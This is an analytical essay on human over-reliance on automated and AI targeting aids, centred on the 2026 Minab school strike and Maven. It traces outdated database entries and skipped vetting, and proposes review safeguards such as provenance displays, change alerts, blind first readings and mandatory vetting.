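The US Army's Patriot system shows how rules and training can produce over-reliance. Patriot uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, classifies each as friendly or hostile, and guides interceptor missiles to the hostile ones. In automatic mode it can fire without a human decision. In semi-automatic mode it identifies and ranks the threats, and a person decides whether to fire.

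During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, somebody mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of failures, "some human and some machine". It also found that the system's displays, software and operating rules did not suit the mission.

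Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace the crews' trust to decisions made well before the war. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. The result was a bias towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", a description quoted in the study.

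In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a track that Patriot had misidentified. That person had the authority to refuse but little preparation for doing so. As the launcher example suggests, trust was also dangerous because nearly every aircraft over Iraq belonged to the coalition, so even a low rate of misidentification would mean that most aircraft labelled "hostile" were friendly. A crew drilled to stop ballistic missiles would not have learned to take this into account.

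The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships and has similar automatic modes, but the Navy taught its crews to rely more on themselves. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning.

That approach did not prevent a worse disaster in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Later analysis found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

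Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present this as a case of bias against automation. It may not have been algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the crew seem to have misread or overlooked the information rather than considered and rejected it. Either way, the machine's correct information did not help a crew who expected an attack. A preference for human judgement also does not guarantee caution. The Navy's manual, for example, told crews that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it did not give the correct electronic reply.

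The comparison supports the idea that people can form different habits with similar machines, depending on what their organisation sets as the default, practises and rewards. It can't show which service had the better approach, because it covers only two systems and a handful of incidents, the wars were different, and no one has compared how many engagements each system got right. Imagery analysts usually have more time than a missile crew, but a headquarters can take away that advantage by demanding more decisions an hour.

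### Losing the skill to disagree

Analysts can overrule a model only if they can read the image unaided, and they may lose that skill if the model does most of the reading. People in aviation have worried about this for years. On 1 June 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 made its speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off. The crew put the aircraft into a stall, failed to recognise it despite an audible warning, and crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the concern afterwards that automation had made pilots too dependent and eroded their skills. They also blame the confusing number of alerts in the cockpit, so the accident is not clear evidence of lost skill. Automation has made flying much safer overall, but it also gives pilots less practice at handling the situations in which they have to take over.

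Medicine is a closer parallel, because doctors also search images for small objects. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. Still, a drop of about a fifth in a few months among experienced doctors is a reason to take the risk of losing skill seriously.

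No published study has measured whether military analysts get worse at reading images after months of using Maven. The effect could be smaller, because analysts still correct labels every day, or larger, because so much of their skill is knowledge of particular places. An analyst who has looked at the same port every week for three years knows which cranes move and where the crews park, which someone who has only confirmed the software's boxes may never learn. New analysts are at the greatest risk because they would not develop the skill in the first place. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also discuss "moral deskilling", the worry that people who leave judgements about the use of force to machines will become worse at making them, but their experiment did not test for it.

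In the launcher example, a modest loss of skill would make the reviewed results much less reliable. Suppose the reviewer now recognises 80% of the real launchers instead of 90%, and wrongly accepts 5% of the other objects instead of 1%. Of the 1,089 detections, the reviewer would then accept 72 launchers and about 50 other objects, and precision would drop from 89% to 59%. This decline would be hard to notice by watching the reviewer, who would still check every image as diligently as before.

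Losing the skill of reading imagery matters more than losing the ability to do long division quickly. A calculator is always at hand and gives the right answer, but models that read imagery fail in predictable circumstances, such as a new country, fresh snow or an unfamiliar type of vehicle. An armed force would need its analysts' own judgement most in the first weeks of a war somewhere new, before developers had retrained the models. It would also need people who could correctly label the new images used for retraining.

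## What does the Minab school strike show about over-reliance?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war against Iran, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US target database still listed the building as part of a naval base, years after it had become a school. Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes, but the Pentagon has not published their findings.

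According to Bloomberg, some staff expected the Maven Smart System to reveal when the intelligence behind a target was old or contradictory, but it did not do so for the school. This differs from the kind of over-reliance that the experiments measured. Nobody has reported that a computer-vision model mislabelled the school or that an analyst accepted a wrong detection.

### What the imagery showed

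The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that a wall between the school and the base was built in 2015, and that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area by 2017. In 2022, more walls went up around what is now a medical clinic in the same complex.

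The New York Times (2026) found further signs in the imagery. The watchtowers near the building were gone, the school had three public entrances, and someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink.

Anyone could have confirmed online that the building was a school. It had a website and had been online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state bodies, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, and others came from the town.

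### How the building stayed on the target list

Every site in the US target database has an identification number, and one agency is responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was probably responsible for the entry for the Minab site.

The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of its target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have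 never been connected to the one that targeting staff use.

That gap mattered in 2019, when an analyst noticed the building had changed and recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official told Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. The New York Times reported that the DIA's "target coding" still marked the building as military when the agency passed it to Central Command. Officers there then worked out the strike coordinates.

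The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were all in place, so it probably already showed a school. Its age is therefore a weaker explanation for the failure to recognise the school than it seems. Perhaps the image was too coarse, or staff used it only to fix the building's position, or they had already seen the building labelled "military" and had no reason to ask what the painted lines on the asphalt were.

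People familiar with the strike also gave the Post conflicting accounts of the intended target. One said the list identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missile had gone astray or staff had mistaken the school for the depot. Later reports point to an incorrect entry on the list rather than a stray missile, but no public account reconciles the two descriptions.

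The military might have caught the mistake if its no-strike list had been up to date. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date when he worked there. He said the office had been updating it, but the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

### Warnings and vetting before the strike

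CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* cites two sources who said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the alerts were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Neither account specifies whether the school's record carried an alert or the warnings covered the whole list, so it is unclear whether commanders ignored a warning about one building or made the different mistake of accepting a general risk across thousands of sites.

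It is also unclear whether anyone vetted the target. The Decoder describes vetting as optional and reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war but may not have requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. But three people who know the process told The Washington Post that, at this speed and scale, older targets may not have been vetted again.

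Semafor's sources said that, as another check, people normally review each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They did not know whether anyone had asked for a closer look at Minab.

### The morning of 28 February

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and called their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. A satellite image from around 10:30 shows the compound undamaged.

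The time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, but a father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told the Post that he reached the school around 11:20 and was waiting at the door for his two sons when the first missile hit. He heard three or four large explosions in all. Both boys, aged 7 and 8, died.

The attack struck at least five buildings in the compound, according to the Associated Press, which could not establish how many munitions hit the school. Bloomberg later reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles had hit the school and its grounds. Eight munitions experts identified a Tomahawk in a video of a strike on a nearby building. Israel denied any part in the attack, and neither Israel nor Iran has Tomahawks.

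Estimates of the death toll vary, partly because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and published no list of names. Airwars identified victims from open sources. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN mission's count, and *Schools Under Fire* gives an early Iranian count.

| Who counted | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
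| Airwars, in Associated Press | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| UN mission, in EconoTimes | 157 | not stated |
| Iranian authorities, in *Schools Under Fire* | 156 | not stated |
| Iranian state media, in Associated Press | 168 | "most" |
| Iranian state media, in The Washington Post | at least 175 | "many" |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the first. Airwars named 157 people, 123 of them children. If the true total is 168 and all 11 unnamed victims were children, 134 children died. Therefore, 168 is more likely to be the total number of deaths than the number of children killed.

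### The unpublished inquiry

The military had evidence within a week that it was responsible for the strike. By then staff had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which check whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. In a third stage, DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official said the separate inquiry was meant to replace it, while another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

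Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that that inquiry began in March, after a preliminary finding that an American missile was responsible. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. According to Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, his claim came from an early CIA assessment of the position of the missile's fins, which the agency dropped within 24 hours after seeing other videos. The officer in charge of the inquiry submitted findings in April to Central Command, which has held them since. By comparison, after a US missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

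Officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave the fullest account of the findings. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary, lists mistaken intelligence, outdated satellite images and excessive trust in Maven as causes. People involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to find old or conflicting intelligence by itself. That expectation was understandable because Maven combines so many sources, but a system can display sources together without comparing them.

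The officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work to reduce civilian harm. Fewer than 20 such staff remained across the Pentagon, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's details. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. The command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied that it had only one person doing this work but gave no other number, according to TribLive.

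Bloomberg's sources named over-reliance as one of several causes of the strike. Despite the newsletter's headline, Bloomberg did not report that the Pentagon blames AI. The sources described a report that outsiders cannot check, and officials may find it easier to blame software, or staff who trusted it, than commanders who ignored warnings.

### The dispute over AI's role

Shortly after the strike, critics suspected that Claude had picked the school. Semafor's sources rejected this in March and blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists over many years. The sources said AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, because a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school.

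Semafor's sources were not responding to Bloomberg's report of what staff had expected of Maven, which came out six months later. The two accounts are also compatible, since assuming that software has checked something is a human error. The officials are too confident in AI's ability to infer what a site is used for, which even the best model in the RRS-10K test did correctly only two-thirds of the time. Finding the school's website would have been a much easier task for a language model with web access.

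Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. No public evidence contradicts the second claim, if "fault" means that the software malfunctioned. But the first claim supports Bloomberg's account, because if Maven was never supposed to identify deficient intelligence, staff who expected it to do so were relying on a check that did not exist.

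Reports also disagree on whether Maven proposed the school as a target. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that it recommended the site. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently. Lowell's description of the process suggests how both could be right. Planners can use Maven to draw a ranked list from the target database, and a query for IRGC sites near the Strait of Hormuz could return the school because the database listed it as military. Maven would then be recommending the school, but only by repeating the database's error.

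David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is very likely right, since US procedure requires it, but that doesn't show what the person thought the software had already checked.

### Was the old database entry enough by itself?

The case for this explanation is strong. The entry was wrong for about a decade, and staff reviewed it more than once in peacetime, when they had far more time than in February. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the military had, in effect, "continued to revalidate" the school after the analyst raised concerns (Kaine, 2026). A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. On this view, the same strike could have happened without AI.

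Repeated reviews add little protection when they rely on the same source. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 20 sites that have become civilian, and each review catches 70% of them. After four independent reviews, the expected number left is 20 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.16. If all four reviewers start from the same label and image, and so make the same mistakes, it is 6. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A shortage of experienced staff would make such shared mistakes more likely.

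The mistake almost certainly would not have happened without the old record, but someone still had to turn that record into coordinates and someone had to approve the strike. The warnings reported by CNN gave commanders a reason to doubt entries of this age. The old record is a sufficient explanation only if every later check would have missed the error even with enough time to do it properly.

### Did the pace remove a check that would have caught it?

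Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and staff had far less time to finalise the first day's targets than in earlier wars. In GZERO Media (2026), Katrina Manson argues that this speed is quietly eroding people's ability to cross-check. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said the systems had largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

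Staff cuts would have made the shortage of time worse. Checking 1,000 targets for signs of civilian use would take 167 hours at ten minutes each, which is long enough to find a school's website. A team of ten could finish in about two working days, while one person would need about four weeks. But the Pentagon may not have asked even the full team to check every target, so restoring the team might not have saved the school.

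The main problem with this explanation is that earlier reviewers, who had no such deadline, also passed the building. Planning for the campaign had taken months and in some cases years. Repeating the old review more slowly in February would probably have given the same result, so extra time would have helped only if staff had used it differently, for instance by ordering a new image and asking what the building was for.

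Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and the Post's source did not know whether the school was among them. If it was, the site may have moved from the database to the strike list without the months of scrutiny that officials describe. That could change this assessment, because the pace would matter much more.

### Did staff believe the software was doing the check?

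This explanation rests mostly on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. It does not establish how many people held the belief, what jobs they had or whether any of them handled the Minab target. People interviewed after a disaster may also remember trusting a system more than they did.

Later changes to Maven are consistent with over-reliance. After the strike, Palantir added functions to the software that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed", Erfan reports. This suggests that the earlier version lacked these functions or performed them badly. But a company would add them after such a strike whether or not its customers had thought the software already had them.

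CNN's account is harder to fit with this belief. If the platform warned commanders that the intelligence was old, and they approved the strikes anyway, they trusted the software too little. Each account could be true of different people. A junior officer building a list might assume that Maven had compared the sources, while a senior commander with thousands of targets dismissed an alert that appeared on many of them. The two mistakes could reinforce each other, because a commander may find it easier to dismiss a warning about old intelligence if staff believe that the software would have detected any real contradiction.

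### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The three explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things about what investigators would find.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The old entry was enough | Unhurried reviews also passed many other sites with outdated entries | Unhurried reviews usually caught such sites |
| The pace removed a check | Nobody vetted the school, and vetting removed similar sites from the list | Someone vetted the school with new imagery and still passed it |
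| Staff thought Maven was checking | Messages or checklists from before the strike treat Maven's check as done | Staff knew Maven's limits, or skipped the same checks when they worked without it |

Much of this evidence should exist. The database's edit history would show who revalidated the entry and when. Maven's logs could show who opened the school's record, which images they viewed and for how long, and whether an alert appeared. Requests for vetting also leave a record. The inquiry's interviews would help establish what people believed, but Cohen reports that Central Command allows only a handful of officers to see them.

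The logs may also be incomplete, since Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI was involved in US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

Investigators could learn as much from the other first-day targets as from the school by re-examining all 1,000 or so with current imagery and public sources. If they found 30 more wrong entries spread evenly across the list, the database would be the main problem. Errors concentrated among the late additions would suggest that the pace was the problem. To test the belief about Maven, investigators could give targeting staff a set of records with some outdated entries planted, and tell half the staff that the software had already compared the sources. If that half opened fewer new images and missed more of the planted errors, the belief would be a plausible cause, though the test could not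 prove that it contributed to the Minab strike.

The evidence so far best supports the outdated entry. The rush to approve old targets comes next, because several of CNN's and the Post's sources describe it. The belief that Maven was checking is plausible but has the least support.

### Could automatic change detection have caught the error?

The changes at Minab were the kind that software can find. At 30 cm per pixel, a 20 m sports pitch is about 67 pixels long. A new wall may be only a pixel wide, but it casts a shadow. The removal of the watchtowers would also have been visible.

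But the software would have found the conversion only if it had compared a recent image with one from 2013 or earlier, when the building was still part of the base. The conversion was complete by 2019, so the school would have looked much the same in an image from that year as in one from February 2026. The walls built around the clinic in 2022 might have prompted a second look at the complex, but they did not change the school. A useful system would therefore keep the image on which an analyst based each classification and compare every new image with it.

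According to Semafor, a target was usually sent for computer comparison only after a human reviewer had flagged an anomaly. At Minab, the change-detection tool would therefore have been used only if someone had already noticed a change.

Running it on every site would produce many alerts, because most places change in ten years. If 5,000 sites were on file and 40% had some new construction, analysts would have 2,000 alerts to examine. At 15 minutes per alert, that is 500 hours of work, or 50 hours each for a team of ten. They could do this during months of planning, but not in the last two days before a war.

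Even then, someone would have to work out that the new wall and painted surface belonged to a school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps. For this building, that would probably have been easier and more conclusive than any image analysis, but it would not help with a school that was not on the map.

In 2019, however, an analyst did detect the changes and wrote them down, but the note never reached the target database. An automatic alert stored in the same unconnected tool would not have reached it either. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, which can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. According to The Yeshiva World, the system still cannot correct the authoritative database.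 If an analyst confirms an alert but nobody amends the entry, the next target list drawn from that database will include the same building.

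## What would make human review effective?

Staff reviewed the Minab school's record several times over the years without correcting it, so a reviewer's approval does not guarantee that a record is correct. Review can work only if the reviewer has time to examine the target and sees evidence that could contradict its label.

### Time per target

A force that strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours strikes one every 86 seconds. Suppose a cell of 20 people handles them all. That was the size of the 18th Airborne Corps's cell, and The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* reports that the company used the same number on an earnings call. If nobody took a break, the cell would have 29 minutes of staff time for each target. Other assumptions give very different answers:

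| Assumptions | Staff time per target |
|---|---|
| 20 people working all 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 people working 12 hours each | 14 minutes |
| The same, but they examine two candidates for each target struck | 7 minutes |
| 200 people working 12 hours each | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 20 people working 125 eight-hour days before the war | 20 hours |

The last row may be the closest for many of the first day's targets in Iran, because planning took months and in some cases years. But an average hides the targets that planners added in the final weeks, and it counts old work as if it were new. An hour spent on the Minab compound in 2012 was no help in 2026, because the building had since become a school.

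Software may also have shortened the planning. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said planning took "a fraction of the time" it had taken for earlier conflicts of this scale, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. He said strikes per day had more than doubled, far below the tenfold increase CSIS claimed.

A larger staff adds working hours, but a single commander who has to approve every target still has 86 seconds for each, unless other officers share the authority. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar complaint at a Washington hearing in September.

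The shortest review time on record is about 20 seconds per target, reported for Israel's Lavender system in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who gave that figure and mostly checked that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine each target independently.

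Even if the figure is right, it is a poor guide to imagery analysis, because Lavender rated people mainly on data about them, such as their communications, not on pictures of the ground. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that only some of the automated tools Israel used in Gaza involve AI. The case does show how little human approval can involve when a headquarters asks only for quick confirmation.

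### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum time for a review, but it requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones and to take precautions before they strike. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, explains both duties using Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the article treats its definition of a military objective and its duty to verify as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

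Article 52 allows attacks only on objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building's past use as a barracks does not make it a lawful target today. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the article requires attackers to presume that it is civilian.

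Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes. What is feasible depends on time, resources and conditions, so a crew with four minutes to stop a missile launch can do less than planners with months to study a fixed building. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile this standard with the use of data years out of date, because the school's conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images.

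A commander may use software to gather and compare evidence but remains responsible for the decision. The United States judges commanders by whether they reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful, given the information available at the time. A commander who relied on Maven would then be judged on whether that reliance was reasonable. A lawyer would probably ask what the commander knew about the software's checks, how old the data was and whether a warning had appeared.

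Marta Bo, a researcher at a Dutch institute for international law, would extend the duty to take precautions to the people who set up the software, including those who may never see an individual target. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she argues that planners can configure such platforms to flag old data and prompt further checks. If they fed in old data without doing this, she writes, that failure would itself violate the duty. Her argument is weaker for Minab if Maven's checks for conflicting intelligence came only after the strike, as later reports suggest.

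An early account of the military's inquiry attributed the Minab school strike to human error. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects that human error is hard to separate from software that shapes how people process intelligence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise argues that AI can amplify an existing failure without causing it. The design of the screen may therefore be relevant evidence in court, alongside the officer's decision.

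Lawyers disagree about criminal responsibility. Just Security argues that a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake based on an old database entry would fall well short of that standard. Bo thinks the failure to verify was so obvious that it could be evidence that the targeting staff consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians. CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence would support her argument, especially if one of those warnings concerned the school. A US military court could also try a service member for dereliction of duty, which requires only negligence. That charge would not apply to civilian analysts or software engineers.

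Under US doctrine, targeting officers are already supposed to consult all sources of intelligence instead of accepting an existing label from a database, and military lawyers are supposed to review targets at each level of command. But an additional legal review will usually miss an error if the lawyer receives the same outdated record as the targeting officer.

### US policy on human judgement

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a minimum review time or list what a person must check.

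The directive covers weapons, such as a missile that chooses its own target. It generally does not cover programs that rank targets for a planner, and the Maven Smart System is mostly decision-support software of this kind. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) interprets the phrase about human judgement as the US approach to all military AI, but a general approach is weaker than an enforceable written requirement.

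The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a Hudson Institute analyst who called this a "big change". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines this and other measures on military AI as signs of emerging safeguards.

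Kahn warns that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch because the computer controls the launch more safely, but who remain responsible. The comparison is limited because engineers can test thousands of launches and learn the result within seconds, whereas a headquarters may never learn that it struck the wrong building. Kahn argues more broadly that armed forces can shape how people work with machines through testing, rules and training.

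### Showing the age and source of the evidence

A map symbol looks equally certain whether the evidence for it is a week or 14 years old. Software could display, beside each target, the date and origin of every image and database entry supporting it. For a building, it should also show when somebody last examined evidence of how the building is used. The date of the last edit is not enough, because a reviewer could update an old entry without checking the evidence and make it look current.

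To prevent the circular reporting described earlier, the screen should also show all copies of one observation as a single source.

Recording these dates takes little work for new records, but staff would have to reconstruct the history of many old ones. People may also ignore the dates, as commanders reportedly ignored warnings before the Iran war. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian, and 600 have old records, including all 20. If the software flagged every old record, only 3.3% of the flagged targets would be civilian, compared with 2% of all targets. A busy commander would soon learn to click past the warning. The software could instead block approval until someone has recorded a fresh check, but at 15 minutes each, the 600 checks would take 150 hours.

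### Alerts when a site changes

Alerts could narrow those 600 records to the ones most worth checking. Suppose software compares each site's latest image with the one an analyst used to label it, and flags 100 sites that have visibly changed, including 15 of the 20 civilian ones. Staff could check the flagged sites in 25 hours, and 15% of those checks would reveal a civilian site.

The other five civilian sites would produce no alert. If staff treat the lack of an alert as approval, those five will be harder to catch than before. The display should therefore distinguish "compared, no visible change" from "no recent image", and should not label either as "verified".

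Change detection works well enough in civilian research to justify a trial. Each alert needs a person responsible for resolving it and a deadline for amending the record. The target should be off the list until that person has resolved the alert.

### A first reading without the machine's answer

An analyst who sees the software's label "barracks" before studying the image may look only for signs of a barracks. To avoid this, the software could hide the label until a reviewer has looked at a recent image and written down what the building seems to be. A second person would then examine any disagreement between the reviewer's answer and the label.

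The evidence for having analysts interpret an image before they see the AI's label is indirect. In the aircraft-recognition surveys, participants gave their own answer before they received advice, and most then kept it. But no group saw the advice first, so the surveys can't show that the order made the difference. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning image analysts to see the label before or after making their own reading.

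At five minutes per building, a blind first reading of 1,000 targets would take 83 hours, or about a day for ten people. Analysts would often answer "can't tell". For vehicle detections, analysts could see where the model found something but not the label it gave, so it would still help them search. They could do this for a random sample and for every detection someone wants to make a target.

### Planted test cases

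People who almost never find errors tend to stop looking for them. Airports deal with this by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and recording whether the screener notices. A targeting system could similarly show reviewers some records with known faults, such as a clinic labeled as a military site.

The results would give commanders a measure of how often staff catch errors, which they lack now. If staff caught 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 55% to 82%. Separate tests could compare the day and night shifts, or measure how the catch rate changes when a headquarters doubles the number of targets.

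At 15 minutes each, 50 planted records would take 12.5 hours of work. The greater danger is that someone could order an attack based on one. The software would have to remove every planted record before the stage at which anyone can issue an order, and engineers would have to test that removal step separately. The planted faults also need to resemble real ones, because staff who easily spot a hospital in the middle of a runway may still miss a school next to a naval base.

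### Explanations and training

Explanations address a different failure, in which a user can't tell why the software recommended something. The experiments described earlier gave mixed results.

The most useful explanation is probably one that the reviewer can check. Given "Military, according to a 2012 record; no later evidence of use", a reviewer knows what to look for. A fluent paragraph from a language model may sound more convincing, but it may not describe how the system produced its ranking. Even good explanations take time to read, and 1,000 of them at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours.

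Training can correct false beliefs about what software does. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend it alongside better design and procedures, and the contrast between Patriot and Aegis crews suggests that how readily crews trust a system depends partly on what they practise. A course for Maven users should cover the models' known mistakes, such as poor detection in snow, and list the checks the software does not make. If some staff expected Maven to find outdated intelligence, as Bloomberg's sources said, an hour on those missing checks could have been more useful than a general lecture on AI.

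An eight-hour course for 100,000 users would take 800,000 working hours, or about 400 person-years. A sensible programme would start with the people who develop, vet and approve targets. The course would also need updating whenever the Pentagon replaced a model.

### Mandatory vetting

If vetting is optional, a rushed headquarters can skip the check that would find an outdated label. A rule would bar planners from adding a fixed site to a strike plan until staff outside the team that proposed the site had verified its current use. Approval would expire after a set period, or sooner if new images showed a change.

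No public figure exists for how many wrong targets US vetting catches. But according to Human Rights Watch, the US military has improved its targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is lawful before approving it. Such steps help most when the second reviewer uses evidence the first did not.

Vetting 1,000 targets at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, or a week's work for 50 people. A headquarters can do that during months of planning. It can't spend two hours vetting a launcher that will move in ten minutes, so the rule would need an exception for urgent targets. That exception should depend on how soon the target could move or attack, not on how soon the commander wants to begin the campaign.

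### Separate civilian-harm staff

Targeting staff have to find ways to strike the enemy, and their commanders often count the targets they produce. A separate team can start by asking who lives, studies or works at the site. It can keep its own no-strike list of schools and clinics, drawn from public maps and local sources, so that a mistake on the target list does not carry over to it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm. The plan built on the work of three of his predecessors, two of them Trump appointees, which suggests that officials in both parties saw a need for it. That support isn't evidence of how many deaths the plan prevented, and the Trump administration cut most of the staff before the Iran war, so the plan wasn't tested there at full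 strength.

A small team could delay a large campaign if it had to approve every target. But it can do much of the work in peacetime by updating lists of protected sites, and during a war it could concentrate on targets in towns and those with old records. The team also needs authority, because a commander can ignore its advice as easily as a warning on a screen.

### Checking the results afterwards

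Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm who founded a centre for military AI research, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is whether anyone "checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up the same mistake. Without assessments, an armed force can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

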